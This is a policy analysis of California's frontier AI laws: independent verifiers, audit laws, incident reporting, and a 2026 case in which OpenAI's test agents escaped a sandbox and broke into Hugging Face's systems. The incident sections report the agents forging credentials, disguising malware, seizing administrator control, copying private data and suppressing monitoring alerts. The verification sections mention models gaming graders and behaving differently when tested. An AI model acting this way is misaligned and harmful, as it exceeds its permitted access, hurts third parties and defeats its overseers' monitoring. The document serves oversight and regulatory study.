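Companies are currently hard to compare, even when they volunteer figures. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research and development, while OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agents' effort for each workday of human labour. These figures don't show which company has automated more of its research. Having both companies answer the same questions on a form would settle that, and would leave them free to choose their own safeguards.

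### How to sort information about incidents

The statute already sets a shorter reporting deadline for imminent threats, but Cal OES still has to decide which reports to investigate first, which to pass on and which to file without further action.

The size of that job depends on the definition of a reportable incident. With a very low bar, officials would get more reports than they could handle. If California required a report on every transcript that a monitoring system flagged, Anthropic alone would send about 5.2 million a year, most of them probably false alarms. A very high bar would keep the list short enough to read but leave out near misses, which often warn a regulator of a problem before it causes harm.

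Officials could also sort incidents by severity. Pistillo's group at Apollo Research, which studies loss of control over AI, distinguishes three degrees, from deviations through bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. Bounded cases could do great damage, but people can still contain them, perhaps only with great effort and expense. Pistillo and colleagues classify this year's break-outs by AI agents as bounded. Cal OES could investigate bounded and strict cases immediately and count deviations to see whether they are becoming more common.

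The weakness of this approach is that nobody may know how serious an incident is in the first few days. Under the 48-hour deadline in the November report, Cal OES would receive earlier and rougher accounts, so it would have to do more of the sorting itself and revise its first judgement as facts came in.

### What SB 53 still lacks

Singer's group names three areas in which California must go further: evaluation, incident reporting and RSI.

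The state's new audit laws only begin to supply evaluators. Moses notes that audits under SB 813 are voluntary. Having one gives a company some help if it is sued over harm, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability. The registry under AB 1405 starts in 2029, and that law does not require developers to hire an auditor either. California will also have to compete for qualified people. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, reports that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits too, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

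Singer's group wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The OpenAI hack fell outside SB 53, a law meant to generate evidence, yet it did more to change policy in 2026 than any filing under the law is known to have done.

The third gap is the most troublesome for a gradual approach. Singer's group warns that RSI could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which progress accelerates very rapidly. Yet SB 53 does not require companies to disclose how much of their research is done by AI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, companies release this information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own measures.

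The pace of AI development is itself a problem for California's lawmakers. Claude led under 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Frontier companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 their agents will become able to develop successors without any human direction or review. The Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53 once a year, and a California bill usually takes effect the following January unless it passes by a two-thirds vote as an urgent measure or lawmakers find another shortcut. Evidence that the state gathers in 2026 might therefore lead to a bill in 2027 and a rule in January 2028. The companies' forecasts may well be too early, but if they are roughly right, the rule would come too late even though the state had the evidence in time.

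### Gradual and mandatory approaches compared

The governor's press release contrasts the November report with the "voluntary approach that has predominated in Washington". That contrast does not fit the Carnegie study, because SB 53 already makes disclosure compulsory. The report and the study differ mainly over what else the state should require, and how soon.

| Question | The Carnegie study | The November report |
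|---|---|---|
| Who designs the safety measures? | The companies, which disclose their evidence | The state sets minimum standards for them |
| Who checks? | Government bodies, with the help of stronger evaluators | Independent verifiers, whose checks are mandatory |
| What should happen on incidents? | Enough information on serious cases must reach the government | Broader reporting, within 48 hours for most incidents |
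| What should happen on RSI? | California must respond to its new challenges | Developers disclose automated research, and the state may cap RSI |
| What is it for at federal level? | Evidence for federal policy | A template, or at least a floor |

Both documents say that SB 53 is not enough. Newsom, who signed the law, has said that it "does a little, not enough", according to ARI. Both also call for more outside checking, better information on incidents and a response to RSI. The November report links outside checking to RSI. In the reactions Newsom collected, AVERI endorses a recommendation that verifiers' first priority should be to monitor steps towards RSI.

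Whether the November report's proposals are premature depends partly on whether the evidence that Singer's group wanted to wait for has already emerged in 2026. It has for incident reporting, where the law did not cover a serious hack. The case for mandatory verification is nearly as good, since lawmakers cannot rely on company disclosures that nobody has checked. Minimum standards are harder, because the state has to know what good practice is before it can require it. The published frameworks could help. If every large developer already tests its models for a certain danger before release, the state could require that test with little added burden on any of them, and add stricter requirements as verifiers report their findings.

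The study's method offers the least support for an immediate cap on RSI, because a cap requires a measure of automation that works for every company. Newsom says the November report proposes transparency into automated AI research. That disclosure would supply some of the missing data, so the legislature could reasonably require it first and, in the same bill, give the state the power to set a cap.

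## State safety standards and independent verification

The agency's central proposal combines minimum state standards with checks by independent verification organizations (IVOs) from training through deployment. The state could also order a company to fix failings. Governor-elect Becerra supports the principle, saying in the Governor of California's collection of reactions that companies "do not get to grade their own safety".

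Under SB 53, each large frontier developer chooses its own tests and safeguards against dangers such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Under the agency's plan, a state standard for this risk might require every such developer to run a certain kind of test before release and to protect the model's weights to a certain level. A verifier might test unfinished versions during training, review the company's evidence before release, and check its monitoring afterwards. If the company had run only half of the required test, the state could order it to run the rest.

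Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project says the proposal would give the state authority to create the standards, which suggests that officials would write them. If so, California could replace an outdated test without waiting a year for a new bill, but a few officials would have a great deal of power over an industry that knows more about the technology than they do.

Legislators considered something similar in the summer of 2026 and dropped it. The June version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to publish a minimum compliance standard and a tougher "advanced safety standard", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The commission would have included two people from AI businesses, an academic, a representative of workers and the attorney general. The version that passed at the end of August has no commission, only working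 groups that help the agency identify standards.

A new bill, the Assure Act, has already taken up the idea of outside auditors. It would also extend California's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 7 December 2026).

### The two audit laws of September 2026

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Both define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). For a frontier developer, an obvious subject for such an audit would be whether the company follows its SB 53 framework.

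SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, lets auditors apply to the Government Operations Agency for designation as IVOs. An auditor can be a person, company, university or nonprofit. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to show their qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI model, employ people with enough technical skill, and are independent of the companies they assess. It must also work out when to suspend or remove an IVO, considering factors such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

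The statute gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, but Newsom's order moved that deadline up to May 2027. The statute sets no date for approving the first IVO.

AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is closer to a trade register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Applicants must pay a fee and provide their contact details, any accreditations, and a description of the standards they use. They do not have to pass an examination, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Most of the law governs registered auditors' conduct. They must follow recognised standards where suitable ones exist, explain the evidence for their results, list anything they could not examine, and keep their records for at least ten years.

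| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies? | Auditors that want the state to designate them as IVOs | Anyone who wants to conduct covered AI audits |
| What does the state consider? | Expertise, methods and independence | Business details and stated procedures |
| What does the auditor check? | The risks of an AI system or model | The controls a company needs to comply with state law |
| When does it start? | Criteria due by 1 January 2028, or May 2027 under Newsom's order | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
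| Must developers take part? | No | No |
| What does an audit mean in a lawsuit? | It is relevant but not conclusive | The law has no rule on this |

Neither law requires verifiers to send their findings to the state, which is an important gap for the November proposal. Under AB 1405, the auditor reports to the company it audited. Under SB 813, an IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, funding and governance, but not on what it found. A developer could therefore keep a damning audit to itself and do nothing about it without breaking either law. The state can order a company to correct a fault only if the state knows about it, so a bill that made verification mandatory would also have to require verifiers to send serious findings to the state.

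### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 originally offered companies a much bigger reward for being audited. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. Under the March 2025 version, a developer certified by a private body would have been immune from such a suit, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). By May, the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). The court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the hospital proved otherwise.

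Under the law Newsom signed, the audit is one piece of evidence among others. The developer can cite it, and the hospital can argue that the auditor missed the problem. But if the auditor had warned the developer about the weakness the criminal used, and the developer had ignored the warning, the auditor's records might become the hospital's best evidence.

The final version is fairer to victims. With immunity, the hospital would have lost its case because of a private body's careless certificate. But the change also removed most of the incentive for companies to volunteer for verification. A careful company may want an audit to reassure its customers, but a company with something to hide gains little from one and may create evidence against itself. This is a good argument for making verification mandatory, at least for the few companies whose models could cause a catastrophe.

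### What an embedded evaluator can see

Outsiders can sometimes audit an AI system without help from its maker. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts that in 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, which Twitter later confirmed. The users needed only photographs to test the tool, because it did one simple thing and anyone could try it.

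A frontier model is much harder to test in this way. An outside tester usually gets a nearly finished model, sends it questions and reads the answers. But the model may behave differently when it detects a test, and the tester cannot see how training shaped its behaviour or what it does when the company uses it internally. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, could follow a model through training, read the records of its work on the company's own systems, and ask an engineer why a team dropped a particular test.

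For example, a model in training might score higher when it hides its mistakes from the program that grades it. The finished model could still answer an outsider's questions about honesty perfectly. Someone with access to the training runs might spot the concealment and could tell the company to fix the grading before it trained the next model.

OpenAI began to allow some of this two days before Newsom's release. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November 2026, says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The company's protocols provide for a secure workspace on its premises and discussions with employees. They also cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication.

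*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's plan to send a team of six to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. The team will examine whether training rewards such subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from a model's reasoning. An outsider with access only to the released model could attempt the tests and perhaps part of the work on detection.

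In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). This is valuable because a good result on a test that cannot detect deception is not reassuring, even if the company reports it honestly.

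The arrangement is still narrower than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Anthropic had pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and their planned work but concludes that the pilot does not meet that commitment. Many AI safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

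An employee who notices something odd can often follow it into another team's files, but Apollo has "scoped rules of access" and may have to ask permission to follow a lead outside the agreed scope. This can cause trouble even if the company has no bad motives, because the people who set the scope will naturally think of the risks they already know about.

Apollo did secure one important protection, which it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. If OpenAI keeps the team away from an important system, the public can at least find out that nobody independent has looked at it. AB 1405 also requires auditors to describe such limits, but only in the report that goes to the company.

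Anthropic proposed fuller terms for a law in a June 2026 framework that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. An evaluator would get the unredacted version of a developer's latest risk report, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. It could not disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, but it could publish almost anything else, including complaints about how the developer had treated it. Anthropic would have to follow these rules itself, yet the public would learn more under them than under California's audit laws.

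### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Anthropic's framework would have each developer hire its own evaluator. The agency left it to the legislature to decide who hires evaluators, which Charlie Bullock of LawAI considered an encouraging sign, but the scheme's independence may depend on that decision.

A verifier that relies on a company for its next contract has a reason to go easy on that company. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, counts such conflicts of interest among the main problems California has to solve. In the longer version of the article republished by the Lost Coast Outpost, Bauer-Kahan says that evaluators have told her they must be careful, "because we want them to let us back in". She worries about what they leave unsaid to keep their access. Unpaid evaluators would face the same problem, because a lab could still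 refuse them access.

Credit rating is the best-known example of how badly this arrangement can go. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of those it had given that rating in 2006. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, as well as flawed computer models and a lack of resources. AI verifiers could easily have the same three problems.

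California's laws address the more obvious kinds of influence. Under SB 813, an IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing their own work or having a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. It also bars people from auditing work they were materially responsible for as employees of the company within the past 12 months. These rules don't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a lenient one the following year.

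The legislature also weakened one of the rules in AB 1405. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law forbids individual auditors to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could start negotiating as soon as their work on it ends. AI companies are always looking for people who can find faults in their models, so this will come up often.

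A company can support its verifier financially without paying a fee. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, investigated the Hugging Face incident using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, whose agents had caused the incident. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, adds that the investigation used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Nothing here suggests that METR softened its findings. But few nonprofits could spend $400,000 on every investigation, and one that had to ask a company for the resources to investigate it would be in a weak position.

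One solution is to have the companies pay for the evaluations but use the agency's idea of having the state assign them. California could, for example, collect $10 million a year from each large frontier developer and assign each one a verifier for a fixed term of three years. A verifier who found something serious in the first year would not lose the next two years' work because of it. The fund could also pay for computing, which would have covered METR's bill.

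Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised the agency, has long argued for a different approach. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require companies to hire one. Competition for customers would give the regulators a reason to develop better and cheaper methods. To keep them from competing by being lenient, the government would set the goals, monitor the results and withdraw the licences of those that failed. SB 813 partly resembles this proposal, since applicants propose their own methods and the agency can end their designation.

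That safeguard works well where failures are frequent. If one private regulator's customers had twice as many car accidents as another's, the government would soon notice. The harms SB 53 covers are rare and enormous, so a lenient verifier might have the same clean record as a strict one for years, until a catastrophe happened. It therefore seems safer for the state to assign the verifier for catastrophic risk. Competition could still improve verification methods, because IVOs could compete for the state's approval instead of the companies'.

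### Scarce evaluators and confidential information

Mandatory verification would need many more evaluators than the voluntary pilots do. Apollo's six people will spend four months at one company on one kind of danger. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If each developer needed a year-round team of six for each area, five developers would need 120 evaluators. According to Johnson, a little over 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a September letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, and not all of them test models professionally. The developers recruit from the same small group and can usually pay more.

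BSA, a software industry trade association, warned in August 2026 that the credibility of any verification scheme depends on the quality of the organisations doing the assessments. BSA opposes the bill, but its objection is fair, because a bad audit may be worse than none if it leads officials to stop checking.

Supporters of IVOs expect demand for verification to increase the supply of verifiers. Nonprofits that depend on grants and occasional invitations cannot hire far ahead, but several years of guaranteed work would allow them to train people. AB 1405 also makes it easier for accounting firms to enter the field by letting licensed accountants meet its independence rules through their profession's standards. These firms know how to sample records and document evidence, although they would need help judging whether a model is deceiving its testers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the nonprofit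 that sponsored SB 813, expects disagreements over "logistics, timing, and costs" but wants governments to start anyway.

California could also begin with fewer checks, such as monitoring steps towards RSI, which AVERI wants IVOs to prioritize. A bill could require verification at two or three companies in its first year and extend it to others as more evaluators became available, although the first companies would object.

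Confidentiality is a more awkward problem, because embedded evaluators need access to information that could do harm if it leaked. They might see unreleased models, training methods worth billions of dollars, and security weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service would want to know about. OpenAI's answer is to have assessors work in a secure environment on its premises. A company can reasonably insist on this, as long as the security rules don't keep evaluators from the evidence.

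An earlier version of AB 1405 prohibited auditors from disclosing confidential information, with some exceptions, but the final law leaves the matter to contracts. A developer could therefore draft a contract that keeps embarrassing findings secret along with trade secrets. The law bars auditing firms from silencing or punishing employees who report the firm's own violations to the authorities. It doesn't extend this protection to the firm's employees who report that the AI company is breaking the law, though California's general whistleblower law may help them. A bill that put evaluators inside AI laboratories should settle this in advance, preferably with a short list of what they must keep secret and a clear right to tell the state about everything else.

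### What verifiers can reliably test

The opponents' best argument is that the science of testing AI is too young for a legal standard. BSA fears that California will favour particular methods and benchmarks before the field has matured. Xinhua reports that BSA also objects to a separate Californian system while national and international standards are still developing. AB 1405 partly reflects this difficulty, since it requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

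Research on frontier models gives some support to this view. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, and that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning progresses. If a statute required models to pass a fixed test, developers might train models that were very good at passing it.

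Anthropic once took much the same position as BSA does now. In 2024 it wrote that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" and that the way to find out was to build a trial testing regime. By June 2026 Amodei was comparing frontier models to aircraft and calling for the government to block the release of those that failed to meet high standards. The tests were still imperfect, but he now considered the risks "clearly here". Waiting for mature methods is also somewhat circular, because evaluators cannot improve their methods much without access that companies are free to refuse.

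SB 813 addresses part of the objection by requiring the agency to revise its criteria as technology and practice change, align them with existing standards where practicable, and let companies reuse audits they have done for similar requirements elsewhere. These provisions should limit duplication, but they cannot fix unreliable tests.

The legislature can avoid much of the problem by choosing carefully what the first standards cover. A verifier can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether it kept the records, who has access to the weights, and whether staff investigated alarms from its monitoring. Accountants and security auditors have checked comparable things for decades. Researchers do not yet know whether a model that passed its tests would behave as well when it had no indication of being observed, and Apollo has gone to OpenAI to study a similar question.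 The state could require developers to let evaluators work on this question, and to publish the findings, well before anyone can certify the answer.

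## Reporting AI incidents after the Hugging Face intrusion

Testing and verification are meant to catch dangerous behaviour before it does damage. When they fail, the state depends on the developer to report what happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion to California.

### What happened in July 2026

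Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the intrusion began during a routine internal test of how well models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The test ran in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have had no access to the public internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An experimental model that the company did not intend to release carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a more restricted form, played a smaller part.

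On 8 July agents got out of the sandbox and onto the internet, where they looked for material to help them complete their test tasks. Hugging Face was a likely place to find it. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the production systems that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with the public models and datasets on the platform.

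Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know who was running the system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on their own network, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

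OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from the same kind of cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal service went down, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, added restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

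### What SB 53 requires developers to report

The text of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident that frontier developers must report to Cal OES:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
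4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The developer has 15 days after discovering the incident to report it to Cal OES, and can amend the report later if it learns more. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law encourages but does not require reports for models below the compute threshold.

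The reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. Cal OES may accept incident reporting under a federal scheme in place of the state's if the federal scheme is substantially equivalent or stricter.

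This secrecy makes sense because an early report may describe a security hole that nobody has fixed yet. In July the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in software that other companies also use. But if OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept quiet too, the public might have learned of the intrusion only as part of the incident count in a state report.

Members of the public can also file reports confidentially through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Hugging Face itself could therefore have reported the attack, although it could not yet have named the developer.

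### Why the intrusion did not meet the threshold

Pho reported in September that the state considered the hack below SB 53's reporting threshold. This is easy to see for three of the four kinds of incident.

Nobody has reported that a frontier model's weights leaked or that anyone was hurt, which rules out the provision on weights. The provision on catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stolen data could count towards the $1 billion, because the statute defines property to include intangible property, but there is no sign that Hugging Face's losses came close to that.

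"Loss of control" describes the July events well in ordinary English, but that provision also requires death or bodily injury, however much property is damaged. A developer would have to report a runaway model that injured one person, but if the model did $900 million of damage to other companies' computers and hurt nobody, neither this provision nor the one on catastrophic risk would apply.

The provision on deception is less clear, because it does not require anyone to have suffered harm. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A model that is supposed to attack a practice target and instead attacks its developer's network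 has arguably gone beyond the evaluation's purpose.

OpenAI would still have had two good arguments against a duty to report. First, the agents fooled OpenAI's computers by forging credentials and disguising malicious software under a trusted name, but a court might not regard this as deceiving OpenAI. Second, the behaviour would have to demonstrate a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A model that can break into one technology company unaided might be able to break into a power company, but the Hugging Face intrusion alone does not prove it. The state's conclusion is reasonable, though less obvious for deception than for the other provisions.

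It is also possible that no provision applied. OpenAI describes the experimental model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but does not give the number of operations used to train either. If each took fewer than 10^26, neither was a frontier model under California law.

A later discovery fits the provision on deception better. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If that happened during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. Whether the behavior increased catastrophic risk would still be debatable, and any report OpenAI sent to Cal OES is confidential.

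### Wiener's criticism and Newsom's side

Senator Scott Wiener blames Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he told the news site Mission Local. He believes SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion because the bill gave the state several ways to trigger its requirements. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's first AI safety bill, also called the veto a mistake and argued that in national security, nobody waits for an attack before deciding how to respond.

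SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July, so a report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company disclosed its role publicly. Wiener's case is stronger if SB 1047 would also have covered the warning signs in May and June, or if its requirement for safety protocols before training would have led OpenAI to build a better sandbox.

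The veto is only part of the explanation. Wiener's SB 53 originally defined reportable incidents more broadly. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended on 5 September 2025, notes that recent amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". It doesn't specify which categories, but they probably include those on model weights and loss of control, since both now depend on death or injury. Without that change, OpenAI might have had to report the July events under SB 53, which Newsom signed.

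Newsom defended himself in 2024 by arguing that regulation should follow evidence. The Future of Privacy Forum quotes his call for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". This is a fair argument against making companies build expensive safeguards for dangers that nobody has yet observed, but it is weak against incident reporting, because reporting is one of the cheapest ways to collect the evidence he wanted.

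Newsom has since changed his position. In his September order, he asked for a definition that would cover the recent incidents, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

OpenAI moved in the same direction. It had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described this as a break with the usual assumption that companies want fewer rules. Now that a large developer is asking for amendments, the legislature should find it easier to widen the definition than it did to keep a wide one in 2025.

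### What a wider definition would change

The November report recommends broader reporting as well as the 48-hour deadline, but the governor's press release does not list the reportable events or name the office that would receive the reports. Cal OES would presumably keep receiving them, since it already has a portal and helped develop the recommendations. To meet the request in Newsom's order, the definition of an incident would have to cover the Hugging Face intrusion, in which nobody was hurt, so California would have to drop the requirement of death or injury for at least some incidents.

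The legislature would still have to decide how early in such a chain of events the duty to report should begin. OpenAI's timeline shows how much this choice matters.

| Event that triggers a report | When OpenAI's staff found out | Due under a 15-day deadline | Due under a 48-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents get onto the internet without permission | About 26 May | About 10 June | About 28 May |
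| Agents take administrator control of an internal system | 5 July | 20 July | 7 July |
| Agents break into another company | 20 July | 4 August | 22 July |

The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. If the law covered only break-ins at other companies, either deadline would have allowed the report to come after OpenAI's public announcement and too late to help. Such a rule would still be useful when a company preferred to say nothing. KQED asks how often models in development have gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it, which nobody in government currently knows.

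A duty to report the loss of an internal system would have been far more useful in July. Under a 48-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to notify Cal OES by 7 July, the day the tests resumed and four days before the break-in. A 15-day deadline would have given it until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

Four days might not have been enough for Cal OES to act, and SB 53 gives it no power to stop a test, though the November report would give the state power to order shutdowns. But the reporting duty could also have affected OpenAI's own response. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July how significant the communication between agents was. If someone had been obliged to describe the events to the state within two days, those leaders would probably have looked at them more closely before the tests resumed.

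An early report could also have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, and OpenAI knew by 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal service, but the companies did not share what they knew until 20 July. Cal OES could have connected the two findings if both companies had reported to it. However, the statute does not include other companies among those who may receive incident reports, so a new bill should let Cal OES warn a likely victim.

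### Missed warnings and trivial reports

A wide definition could bring in more reports than Cal OES can handle. When the California Legislature passed SB 53, it expected Cal OES's work under the law to cost perhaps a few million dollars a year. That estimate assumed a narrow definition and few reports.

The number of serious cases seems manageable. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reports that Attorney General Bonta has counted 80 known incidents involving "loss of control". Even if all 80 had happened in one year, Cal OES would have received fewer than two reports a week. It is unclear what Bonta counted, and a legal duty to report would reveal more cases, but ten times as many would still mean only about 15 reports a week.

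Small incidents are harder to deal with because their importance may become clear only later. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent that could not open the links it needed for a spreadsheet task tried and failed to get onto the internet through an internal service. Days later, other agents began leaving each other messages on the same service, and by 26 May they had used information from those messages to get online. An official who received a report on 8 May would have read about a failed attempt to finish a spreadsheet and almost certainly taken no action.

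RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* advises governments to consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and potential incidents as well as actual harm. These reports needn't all have the same deadline. In American aviation, for example, operators must immediately notify investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents, while pilots can report lesser problems confidentially to a separate programme run by NASA.

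California could do something similar. Developers would have 48 hours to report any case in which a model gained unauthorised access, inside or outside the company. The regular summaries that large frontier developers already send Cal OES could include a count of failed attempts and a few examples. The May attempt would then have appeared in a table, and a sudden rise from five attempts to 500 would give officials reason to call the developer. Officials would miss some warnings this way, but they would have time to read the reports they received.

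Industry groups also object that short deadlines leave too little time to establish the facts. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that even 15 days might not be enough, according to the California Legislature. They are right that early accounts will contain mistakes. On 19 July OpenAI had no indication that the activity on its network was connected to Hugging Face, and it learned of the connection only the next day. But a first notice can be short and the company can correct it later, as SB 53 already allows. A bill that cut the deadline to 48 hours should make clear that an honest mistake in the first notice carries no penalty.

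### Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Rubio-Licht reports that the suit's two main claims rest on laws other than SB 53. That is consistent with the state's view that SB 53's reporting rule did not cover the intrusion.

Bonta claims, among other things, that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law through deceptive business practices. In the complaint, which Boone quotes, he calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive and alleges that it developed models that cheat on tasks, try to deceive the systems monitoring them and attack third parties. According to Rubio-Licht, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of ignoring opportunities to prevent the attack and withholding information from regulators.

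The other claim is public nuisance, under which a court can hold a company liable for interfering with a right that the public shares, in this case the right to a safe and secure internet. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. He wants the court to order the company to change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones and pay civil penalties.

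OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. The argument that other labs face the same problem may hurt OpenAI as much as it helps, because if every lab knew that agents might misbehave in this way, a court could reasonably ask why OpenAI's sandbox was not more secure.

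Tess Vartanian, a legal fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that both claims rest on "novel, untested legal arguments". Plaintiffs have typically brought public nuisance claims over harms from products such as firearms and opioids, and unfair competition claims over practices such as false advertising or price-fixing. An AI agent breaking out of an internal test does not closely resemble any of these.

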